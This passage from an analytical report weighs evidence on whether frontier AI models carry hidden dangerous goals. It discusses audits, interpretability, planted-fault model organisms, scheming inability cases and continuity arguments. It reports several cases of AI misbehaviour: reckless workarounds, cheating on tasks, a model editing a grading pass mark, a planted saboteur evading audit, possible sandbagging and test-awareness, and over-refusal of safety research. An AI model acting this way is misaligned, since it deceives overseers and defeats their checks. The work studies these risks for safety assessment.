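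AI developers can sometimes get both kinds of evidence. Claude had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in the model's training data that made it respond cautiously to prompts with certain stylistic features, then showed that these features affected how often it refused. Nobody has made such a comparison for dangerous goals in a first model, so a developer has to rely mainly on mechanistic evidence.

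### Incentives in training

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text (pretraining), then on narrower data and tasks (post-training). Many of these tasks take place in environments, simulated settings that reward the model for good results. If an environment gave higher rewards to models that gained more control, it could teach a model to seek control elsewhere. Evidence about such incentives bears on the second of the four events, that a training process of this kind yields a model with dangerous goals.

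In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists five ways in which training might go wrong:

| Source of misalignment | What happens | Signs in post-training data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Training rewards a bad behaviour, and the model repeats it in similar situations | Yes |
| Emergent | Training rewards one bad behaviour, and the model develops different and possibly worse ones | Yes |
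| Pretraining | The model learns a bad behaviour from its first body of text, and later training fails to remove it | No |
| Proxy | Examples that each look harmless add up to a wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive | The model hides its reasoning and deliberately produces harmless-looking data | No |

An audit of the training environments is most useful against the first two. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for rewards that a model could earn by cheating or that conflict with the instructions. The company found and fixed many problems this way, but it missed some environments and trained Mythos Preview on them. It has not measured what share of the problems the audit catches.

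A separate audit looked for incentives to seek power. An early version of Mythos Preview read about each environment and scored it out of 100, considering whether it encouraged goals that reached into the wider world and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model earn a high reward. None of the scored environments got more than 18. The scoring repeatedly failed for 0.3% of environments, which staff checked by hand. They also reviewed every environment with a score above 5 and found nothing concerning.

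This is decent evidence against obvious incentives to seek power. But a score of 18 does not mean an 18% probability, and Anthropic says it knows of no satisfactory crisp definition of what it was trying to measure. The manual review also could not catch an environment the model had wrongly scored at 3.

A developer could estimate how many problems an audit missed by using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams audit the same environments separately. One finds 40 problems and the other 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 problems, so it probably found about half of all problems, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the teams found 70, leaving about 30. More would remain if both teams tended to overlook the same subtle problems.

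To estimate the probability of the second event, the developer would also need to know how often training on such an environment produces a dangerous goal. It could measure this by repeatedly training small models with and without the environment, but would then have to argue that a much larger model responds the same way.

Mythos Preview shows why the size of an effect matters. During training, Anthropic saw the model cheat on some tasks but could not tell how this would carry over to real use. When Anthropic first deployed the model internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Early versions then took reckless measures to get around obstacles. Anthropic thinks this was mainly accidental misgeneralisation, which it would not expect to see directly in training data. The audits therefore covered places where the model's most important fault had left few traces.

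Anthropic also found that, because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards had access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This created an unintended incentive, because the model could learn to write reasoning that earns rewards whether or not it reflects how the model reaches its answers. Anthropic does not know whether this had a significant effect. It seems right that in August 2026 Anthropic concluded only "somewhat unlikely" from its training evidence.

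### Looking inside the finished model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. Their work is mainly relevant to the third event, that this finished model already has dangerous goals, because such goals must have some basis in its weights even if its output never mentions them.

A model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason. In the pre-release assessment of Mythos Preview, researchers therefore identified patterns of internal activity associated with being tested, suppressed them, and reran automated behavioural tests. Anthropic reports that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful standing instructions. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

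The researchers intervened on the mechanism and compared the results, so this is evidence of difference-making as well as of mechanism. If Mythos Preview had been suppressing a strong tendency to deceive whenever it noticed a test, one would expect the intervention to bring some of that tendency out. It is less clear how strongly to expect this. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose such a model and did not use it in its most realistic tests.

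Another tool, which Anthropic used in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, translates a model's internal activity into words. One network describes a snapshot of this activity, and a second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions but does not guarantee true ones. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being in a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The tool detected this awareness in tests even when Claude almost never mentioned it.

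A figure like 26% can help an assessor decide how much to trust other tests. Suppose a dangerous model always passes a test that it recognises and passes half of the others, while a safe model passes every test. If the dangerous model recognises 26% of tests, it passes each one with probability 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5, or 0.63. Ten independent passes divide the odds of danger by about 100. If the dangerous model never recognised a test, ten passes would divide the odds by about 1,000. But the model might recognise tests for dangerous goals more often than it recognises a coding benchmark.

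Researchers can turn an interpretability result into a probability only if they know how often the method would miss a dangerous goal and how often it would raise a false alarm. Before the latest of these results, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote that nobody had yet shown any interpretability technique to be robust enough to support a safety case.

A complete theory of how networks compute could support a safety probability the way mechanics supports predictions about asteroids, but researchers are now putting less effort into finding one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into components. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular misbehaviours.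 One reason for the change is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. This makes internal evidence more valuable, but for now that evidence consists of partial readings, and researchers understand the errors in them less well than astronomers understand the errors in their own measurements.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers train models to have known faults so they can measure how often their auditing methods miss something. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. They can check an audit's findings against the planted fault, whereas they don't know the right answer for an ordinary model.

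Anthropic counts four exercises in which it tested its auditing methods on such models. The audits found the misalignment in the first three. In the latest, the model introduced bugs into code only after people had used it several times with the same external memory file, and the audit missed this behavior. In an earlier experiment, an automated audit found seven of ten quirks that models had been given through their instructions.

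If an audit misses three of ten dangerous test models and never flags a safe one, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and lowers a 5% probability of danger to about 1.6%. But with only ten dangerous models tested, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which would put the lowered probability anywhere from 0.4% to 3.3%.

More planted faults would narrow that interval, but they might not be representative. Researchers choose faults they can think of and know how to install, and a goal that emerged by accident in a more capable model could be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines whether models with planted faults, called model organisms, are valid stand-ins. It gives an auditing model 163 organisms with planted biases in their medical reasoning and tests whether measures of an organism's quality predict how well the audit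 finds its bias.

*Pando* (2026), a large experiment on interpretability tools, used simpler faults. Researchers trained 720 models to make decisions by following randomly chosen rules. Another AI saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with readings from inside the model, and had to predict further decisions. When a model explained its rule truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any method that used internal readings. Internal access helped only when a tool picked out the features the decisions depended on, and most tools did not. A safety assessor cares most about models that don't explain themselves truthfully, so a tool's average performance on cooperative models would be a poor guide to its miss rate.

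Researchers also use these experiments to study the second event, by changing the training process and checking whether the model becomes misaligned. Anthropic has produced misaligned models, but has not found that small changes to its normal training readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It did this work on versions of Claude Sonnet 4, and says that Mythos Preview's far greater capability "significantly limits" its confidence that the findings carry over. Deriving a probability from such experiments would require the number of training variations tried, the share that produced a dangerous goal, and a reason to think that share stays similar at the new capability level.

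### Showing that a model lacks the ability

A developer can also argue that its model could not cause serious harm even if it had dangerous goals. Such inability arguments apply to the fourth event, serious harm during a year of deployment, but not to the second or third.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind about scheming, meaning knowingly and covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a scheming model under ordinary oversight could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had at least basic situational awareness, meaning it could reason about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model did not have both abilities at the levels required.

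*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) is a critique that took six people about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests. But they found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

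Their most interesting objection is to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past ordinary checks and caused the damage without anyone needing to hide anything for long.

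The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, and both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate harm. The CrowdStrike outage is still a serious counterexample, because someone who wanted to cause such an outage would need a change that looked like an ordinary mistake, and that may not require the stealth of the most skilled humans.

The reviewers also judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked those abilities in deployment. DeepMind had not shown that the model had performed as well as it could, and extra tools or memory might have made it more capable. The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence as likelihood ratios but declined to publish figures, because the required estimates were too subjective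 and the tests overlapped.

To turn such an argument into a number, a developer would need the probability that severe harm requires the ability and the probability that a model with the ability would score as badly as this one did. No test of the model can provide the first. Tests on models with known abilities, including some trained to underperform on purpose, could help estimate the second.

Inability arguments also stop holding once models gain the missing abilities. The reviewers note that developers are working to improve many of these abilities because they make a model more useful. Bowman (2025) remarks in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody is watching. By September 2026, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection.

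### When the argument itself may be wrong

Each of these kinds of evidence supports a low probability only if certain premises are true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that they aren't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

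A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the probability of catastrophe is 1% if it is unsound. The total probability is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. This is roughly a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

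| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | about 1 in 92 |

The second row shows that a lower reported risk makes no difference if the argument for it is no more reliable. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. In the last row the correction hardly matters, because the reported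 risk was already high.

Ord and colleagues point out that if a report puts the risk at one in a million, there is far more room for the true risk to be above that figure than below it. They agree that, in general, an error can also mean the true risk is lower.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't give people reason to fear every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The probability of disaster if the main argument fails, P(*X* | not *A*), should therefore depend on whether there are plausible mechanisms for it. A capable AI model with access to important systems could cause harm in several plausible ways, and there is no reason to expect the risks to cancel out.

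A second argument can reduce the total risk if it is likely to hold when the first one fails. Suppose the example above had a second argument for the same one-in-a-million figure, also with a 1% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 1% only if both fail. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. If the second argument fails half the time when the first does, the total is about 51 in a million. Safety arguments for AI could easily fail together, because several of those above would be undermined if the model had recognised its tests and deliberately underperformed.

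Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is the law of gravity, and the model includes the asteroid's position and the other bodies that pull on it. If the calculations can go wrong independently of the rest, the probability that everything is in order is:

P(*T*, *M*, *C*) = P(*T*) P(*M* | *T*) P(*C*)

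American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. They made this mistake even though they understood the general theory well. AI assessors could also leave out an important mechanism, and they have a weaker theory to work from. They have to ask whether rewards shape goals in the way developers suppose, whether an audit covers the rewards that matter, and whether the software worked as intended, since it failed to do so in 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes.

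### A record for arguments

The 1% chance of an unsound argument has no obvious source. Ord and colleagues look for a frequency to base it on, and their candidates differ enormously. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model gave an estimate of 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained errors, as did about 88% of the spreadsheets that auditors examined. A mechanistic argument seemed to avoid the reference class problem, but estimating the chance that the argument is unsound also requires choosing a reference class.

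The best reference class would be past safety arguments of a similar kind, but one would still have to decide what counts as a failure. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in the United States, started up, physicists calculated that its risk of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Five years after it began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The calculation relied partly on the Earth's survival, but people would find that their own planet had survived even in a universe where most planets had not. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion, so the conclusion was still reassuring even though the argument was unsound. In the case of Castle Bravo, the flaw made the conclusion false. A record that counted both cases simply as failures would help in estimating P(not *A*) but would be of little use for P(*X*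 | not *A*).

A strict frequentist needs a reference class before P(not *A*) has a meaning. An assessor who treats the probability as a credence doesn't need one, and can instead judge how likely each premise is to be false. Suppose someone assessing an inability argument thinks there is a 20% chance that severe harm is possible without exceptional stealth, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The total risk is then at least 0.2%, however badly the model does on stealth tests.

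Still, people who have built an argument are poor judges of its hidden flaws, since they would have corrected any they noticed. A record of similar arguments is a useful check on their confidence, even if it does not define the probability. The record may mislead, and the formula may be misapplied. Ord and colleagues consider this possibility in an example where their method raises a reported risk from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who is 90% sure that they are wrong, and that the report's figure should stand, still gets a risk of about one in ten million.

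For AI, a track record of safety arguments would be easier to build than one of first models. There are few capability levels, but each safety case has many premises, and developers can find out within months whether some of them were true. For example, Anthropic learned that its audit had missed problem environments and that one model organism could escape detection. Before each release, reviewers could write down such premises and the developer's confidence in them, perhaps collecting hundreds over time, and later count how many had failed. The count would be least informative about premises that nobody can check, such as the claim that no model has successfully hidden its goals, and a low probability may depend most on those premises.

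## Extrapolation from less capable models

A developer with the first model at a new capability level has usually built several less capable ones, and people may have used those for months. If none of them turned out to be dangerous, that is some reason to expect the same of the new one. This inference is the continuity argument, and it has four premises:

1. The developer made the earlier models in much the same way as the new one.
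2. If any of them had been severely misaligned, people would have noticed signs of it.
3. Nobody noticed any.
4. The new model resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter.

The conclusion of the continuity argument is that the new model is probably not severely misaligned. An evaluator who followed Reichenbach's rule would only apply the earlier models' failure rate to the new one. The continuity argument also depends on the claim that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and a jump in capability is a reason to doubt that claim. Even if the argument is sound, it covers only the model's goals and dispositions, not how much damage a more capable model could do with them.

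### Anthropic's conditions for later models

In its October pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 partly through its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. People had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and Anthropic's staff and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of dangerous objectives in it without finding a viable attempt at sabotage. Sonnet 3.7 had also behaved much the same in tests as in public use. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, one would expect a clear difference between the two settings.

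Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 was not hiding its abilities, because its models had become more reliable gradually. If Opus 4 were faking its frequent mistakes, models would have had to change quickly from truly unreliable to reliable, able to fake unreliability, and inclined to do so.

Anthropic wanted the report to apply to later models as well, so it listed the assumptions behind its conclusion and gave examples of what would call each into doubt. These are some of them:

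| Assumption | What would call it into doubt |
| --- | --- |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as many episodes of reward-based training, or pretraining gains worth a fivefold increase in computing |
| The alignment tests still work | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress, or much more of it happens outside readable text |
| The tests can detect skill at deception | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on a sabotage test |
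| People can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour |

Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions after a lightweight audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, because Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities and both models were more aware of being tested. Their failure shows that the conditions could exclude some models. Anthropic had released both models before it finished the report, so the report was already out of date for them when it appeared.

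A weakness of the fivefold limit is that Anthropic measured it from the previous widely used model that the report covered, so the starting point could move. Three successive models, each with four times the training of the one before, would all stay within the limit, but the last would have 64 times the training of the original. Other conditions might catch such a model, since Anthropic measured progress in reasoning from Opus 4 itself and required an audit of nearly every newly trained model.

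Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives the company's clearest account of the argument's limits. The report calls it "not a fully general form of argument", so Anthropic could not use it to declare all its future models safe in advance. The argument requires experience with an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable than the new one, and showed no significant warning signs although many people were watching and searching for them. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.5 met these conditions.

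Anthropic described two ways the argument could still fail. Somebody might tamper with the training data, which could change a model's goals even if the rest of the training stayed the same. Or an earlier model might have had a dangerous goal but hidden it to avoid getting caught, in which case its clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic considered the second very unlikely for its models at the time, because it expected to see failures from less cautious models first.

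Two months later, Anthropic applied the argument to Mythos Preview but gave it "less overall weight" because the jump in capability was unusually large. It still thought the argument provided some evidence, because the parts of model development most relevant to alignment had stayed similar. Anthropic combined this evidence with what it knew about the training and arrived at a "moderately strong prior belief" that Mythos Preview had no coherent dangerous goals.

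The April report had no table of conditions for later models. Anthropic wrote instead that it would probably redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result, because small details of the final training can greatly affect alignment. It also expected to assign higher risk to a much more capable model with the same behavioural tendencies as Mythos Preview.

### METR's reviews

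METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that the report also covered Opus 4.1. One of its criticisms was that readers couldn't tell how much of the case rested on each of continuity, test results and informal observation. It was therefore unclear how much the conclusion would change if the continuity argument failed.

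Some of METR's other objections concern whether people would have noticed a misaligned predecessor. Anthropic expected a scheming model to reveal its scheming in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing about it, especially if training had discouraged it from revealing such thoughts. Anthropic had at first told METR that training applied negligible pressure of this kind, but after investigating further it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

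METR also thought a misaligned model might want to hide its abilities so that researchers would misjudge long-term trends while it waited for a more capable successor or a better opportunity. In that case, the gradual progress that the continuity argument relies on would be partly an illusion. METR still considered hidden misalignment in Opus 4 unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models.

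METR criticised the continuity argument more directly in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. METR had seen unpublished details of the changes since Opus 4.5 and judged them too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. It wanted Anthropic to support its claim of similarity with evidence, such as experiments in which comparable changes in scale and training had left alignment largely unaffected. METR classed this as a minor issue, one very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and did not withdraw the criticism after Anthropic revised the report in March.

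METR's own tests partly supported the complaint. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. Cheating on a task is very different from sabotage, but the increase suggests that an undesirable tendency can change noticeably between two models that their developer considers similar.

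METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but in its summary of the review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence comes from Opus 4.6's own record, so someone deciding whether to release the model would not have had it. METR also limited its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on the risk that AI might automate AI research, to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and noted that the review therefore does not apply to Mythos Preview.

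### Ten clean predecessors

Neither Anthropic nor METR quantified the continuity argument. Anthropic said in the pilot report that it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. But an example with invented figures can show how strong the argument could be.

Suppose a developer has built ten models, none of them dangerous, and regards the eleventh as exchangeable with them. Cases are exchangeable if nothing known makes one likelier to fail than another, so that shuffling them would not change anyone's probabilities. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such cases. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start, then after *n* cases without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is:

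P(next case fails) = 1 / (*n* + 2)

With ten clean predecessors, the rule gives the eleventh model a risk of 1 in 12, or 8.3%. It does this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. Adding half of each, as the rocket regulators' draft method does, would give 4.5%. Both figures are far above one in a thousand, and the record is compatible with much higher rates. If 26% of models from this developer were dangerous, ten safe ones in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, so an analyst would report a 95% upper bound of about 26%.

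The calculation treats the ten models as separate pieces of evidence, but developers often build one model from another or reuse the same data and tests. If the ten models came from five separate training efforts, and the models from each effort were either all safe or all dangerous, the risk would be 1 in 7, or 14%.

The estimate also assumes that people would have noticed if an earlier model had been dangerous. If they had a 50% chance of noticing each dangerous model, the risk for the eleventh model would be about 17%, twice the original figure. If they had no chance of noticing, the ten clean records would provide no evidence of safety, and the risk would stay at the 50% that Laplace's rule gives before any evidence.

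Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend. A developer's models come in an order, from less to more capable, and anyone who thinks capability affects the risk has a reason not to shuffle them. Let *s* be the probability that the new model is exchangeable with its predecessors, and *r* its risk if it isn't. The total risk is then:

P(failure) = *s* / (*n* + 2) + (1 − *s*) × *r*

If *r* is 30%, an assessor who is 90% sure that the models are exchangeable gets 0.9 × 1/12 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 10.5%.

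| Probability that the models are exchangeable | Risk after 10 clean predecessors | Risk after 1,000 clean predecessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Adding more clean predecessors lowers the risk a great deal in the top row and hardly at all in the third. If there is a 10% chance that the new model differs in some way that matters, the risk stays at 3% or higher no matter how many clean predecessors there are. To get it down to one in a thousand, the assessor would have to be at least 99.7% sure of exchangeability, even with an endless clean record.

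Anthropic in effect lowered *s* when it gave the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview. The record of earlier models can't provide *s*, because none of them was at the new capability level. It can't provide *r* either, because *r* is the risk for a model to which that record doesn't apply. An assessor could take *r* from the class of first attempts, but the answer would then depend on the choice of class.

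### The worst prior an assessor will accept

Few people think that every failure rate is equally likely. Laplace's starting assumption gives only a 1% chance that the rate is 1% or lower, which many developers would find far too pessimistic. Engineers who assess safety-critical software also find it hard to defend a complete prior, so Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference.

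An assessor using the method states only what they are prepared to defend, such as "I am 80% confident that our training produces a dangerous model at most 1% of the time". Many priors fit that statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the highest risk after updating on the evidence, and reports that risk.

For ten clean, exchangeable predecessors, the worst prior that fits the statement puts 80% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1% and 20% on a rate of about 11%. Under this prior, the next model has a 1.8% chance of failure. The second rate is about 11% because ten clean models would be strong evidence against a much higher rate, and a much lower rate would add less to the risk.

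| Confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% | Worst-case risk for the next model |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 1.4% |

These "conservative" figures are well below Laplace's 8.3%. The method assumes the worst about anything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it accepts what the assessor asserts. An assessor who asserts nothing gets a worst case close to 100%, because someone who started out certain that 99% of models are dangerous would still believe it after seeing ten safe ones. The method therefore still needs a prior belief about training, but it reduces that belief to one sentence that a reviewer can challenge.

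*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) applies this approach to a case much like the continuity argument, where an old system's record is used to assess its replacement. It shows that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one gives optimistic predictions once the new system has passed some tests. This is true even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable, which would seem to make the prior cautious.

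For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the old software has a flaw that makes it fail on one task in ten, and a 50% chance that it never fails. The new version is the same except that the flaw, if present, makes it fail on only one task in a hundred, so it is certainly no worse. Engineers test the new version on 100 tasks and see no failures.

| | With the old version's prior | With the new version's actual prior |
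| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure on a task, before testing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a flawed version passes all 100 tests | 1 in 38,000 | 37% |
| Chance of failure on the next task, after testing | 1 in 376,000 | 1 in 373 |

The improvement made the flaw harder to find. An engineer who used the old prior would put the probability of the flaw about a thousand times too low and conclude that the tests had almost certainly ruled it out.

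A developer can easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose its new model is its best aligned so far. The developer might start with the failure rates of earlier models, which seems cautious, and then update on the new model's clean test results. But if the new model's remaining faults are rarer, tests are less likely to reveal them, and a test set large enough for its predecessor may be too small.

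Other parts of the comparison with replacement software apply less well to AI. Replacement software often does the same job as the old version, so engineers can draw test cases from the old version's work. A more capable AI model is given longer tasks and wider access, and it may recognise when it is being tested. "Thought to be better" is also ambiguous for AI. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was better aligned than its earlier models but did not think it was safer overall.

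### Trends across model sizes

The continuity argument treats past models as roughly alike. Researchers can also look for a trend among models of different sizes and extend it to the next one. The new model can then differ from the old ones, as long as the trend continues.

Even the direction of the trend is unclear. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 simulated workplace tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a performance target. In one, a model had to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial from a database containing only 30. Each task had one version that demanded the result and another that only encouraged it. Four AI judges scored each run for deliberate misconduct.

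The researchers compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The Qwen3.6 models, from Alibaba, were a 27-billion-parameter model and the much larger Max-Preview.

| Change from the smaller to the larger model | gpt-oss | Qwen3.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe to unsafe | 10 | 1 |
| Unsafe to safe | 4 | 13 |
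| No change | 66 | 66 |

In gpt-oss, 12.5% of all 80 cases went from safe to unsafe. The smaller model had been safe in only 57 of them, so the larger one misbehaved in 17.5% of the cases where the smaller one hadn't. But the gpt-oss result could easily be luck. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. A split as uneven as Qwen's 13 to 1 would occur only about once in 550 times. (Both figures treat the 80 cases as independent, although each task appears twice.)

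Individual runs suggest how a larger model can behave worse than a smaller one. In one task, a model had to grade students and ensure that at least 85% passed. The smaller gpt-oss ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until every student passed. With Qwen, greater ability helped the model behave well. The task was to order tests for a patient while keeping their cost low. The smaller model left out a scan that the symptoms called for, while the larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered the scan.

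Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of misconduct rose in four families and fell in five, but only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. A forecast that GPT-5.5 would have the same rate as GPT-5.1 would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

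These results come from one artificial set of tasks, and the researchers say the benchmark can't measure how often incidents happen in real use. They still directly test continuity for a kind of observable behaviour. The Claude Opus results leave hardly any trend to extend, because version 4.5 misbehaved in 1.3% of runs and version 4.7 in none. With only 40 tasks, a score of zero is also compatible with failures on up to about 9% of similar tasks.

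### Why a fitted line may point too low

Even a trend that fits existing models well can be misleading about larger ones. In a paper from October 2026, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, studies how the work needed to make a model safe grows with the model. For each type of risk *r*, the "alignment burden" is the effort a given method needs to bring the model to a fixed safety target:

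*B*ᵣ(*N*) = *a*ᵣ *N*^*α*ᵣ

*N* is the model's size or capability, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly the burden grows. If the budget for safety work grows in proportion to *N*, the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget when *α* is below 1 and eventually exceeds it when *α* is above 1.

Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of such terms with different exponents, a line fitted to small models underestimates the exponent for larger ones. In an invented example, a common problem takes 99 units of work in a small model and has an exponent of 0.5, while a rare problem takes 1 unit and has an exponent of 1.5.

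| Relative size | Common problem | Rare problem | Actual total | Forecast from the two smallest sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 313 | 32 | 345 | 345 |
| 100 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 1,188 |
| 1,000 | 3,131 | 31,623 | 34,753 | 4,095 |

A researcher who measured only the two smallest models would find an exponent of about 0.54 and conclude that safety work was getting relatively easier. Their forecast for a model a thousand times the original size would be too low by a factor of more than eight, because the rare problem accounts for most of the safety work at that size.

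The proof works with the local exponent, which is the slope of the total burden when both axes are logarithmic. This slope is an average of the individual exponents, weighted by each problem's share of the burden at that size. As models grow, the problems with the largest exponents take up a larger share. The slope therefore rises, at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents:

d*α*/d ln *N* = Var(*α*) ≥ 0

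The *α* on the left is the local exponent of the total. A variance can't be negative, so the curve can only bend upwards, and a straight line fitted to the small models lies below it at every larger size. The underestimate is worse if undetected problems grow at least as fast as detected ones.

The result holds only if every term is positive, the terms add up, and each follows a power law with a fixed exponent. If some problems level off in larger models, or disappear because only weak models make those mistakes, a fit to small models may overestimate the burden instead. Canale's theorem therefore gives developers a reason to check whether the slope is rising at the top of their range and to measure different risks separately, but it doesn't show that alignment gets harder with scale.

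Canale also found that, for small text-classifying models, the computing needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times the size needed about four times as much. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the model expressed. Both are well below 1, but the local slopes approached 1 among the largest models, as the theorem would suggest.

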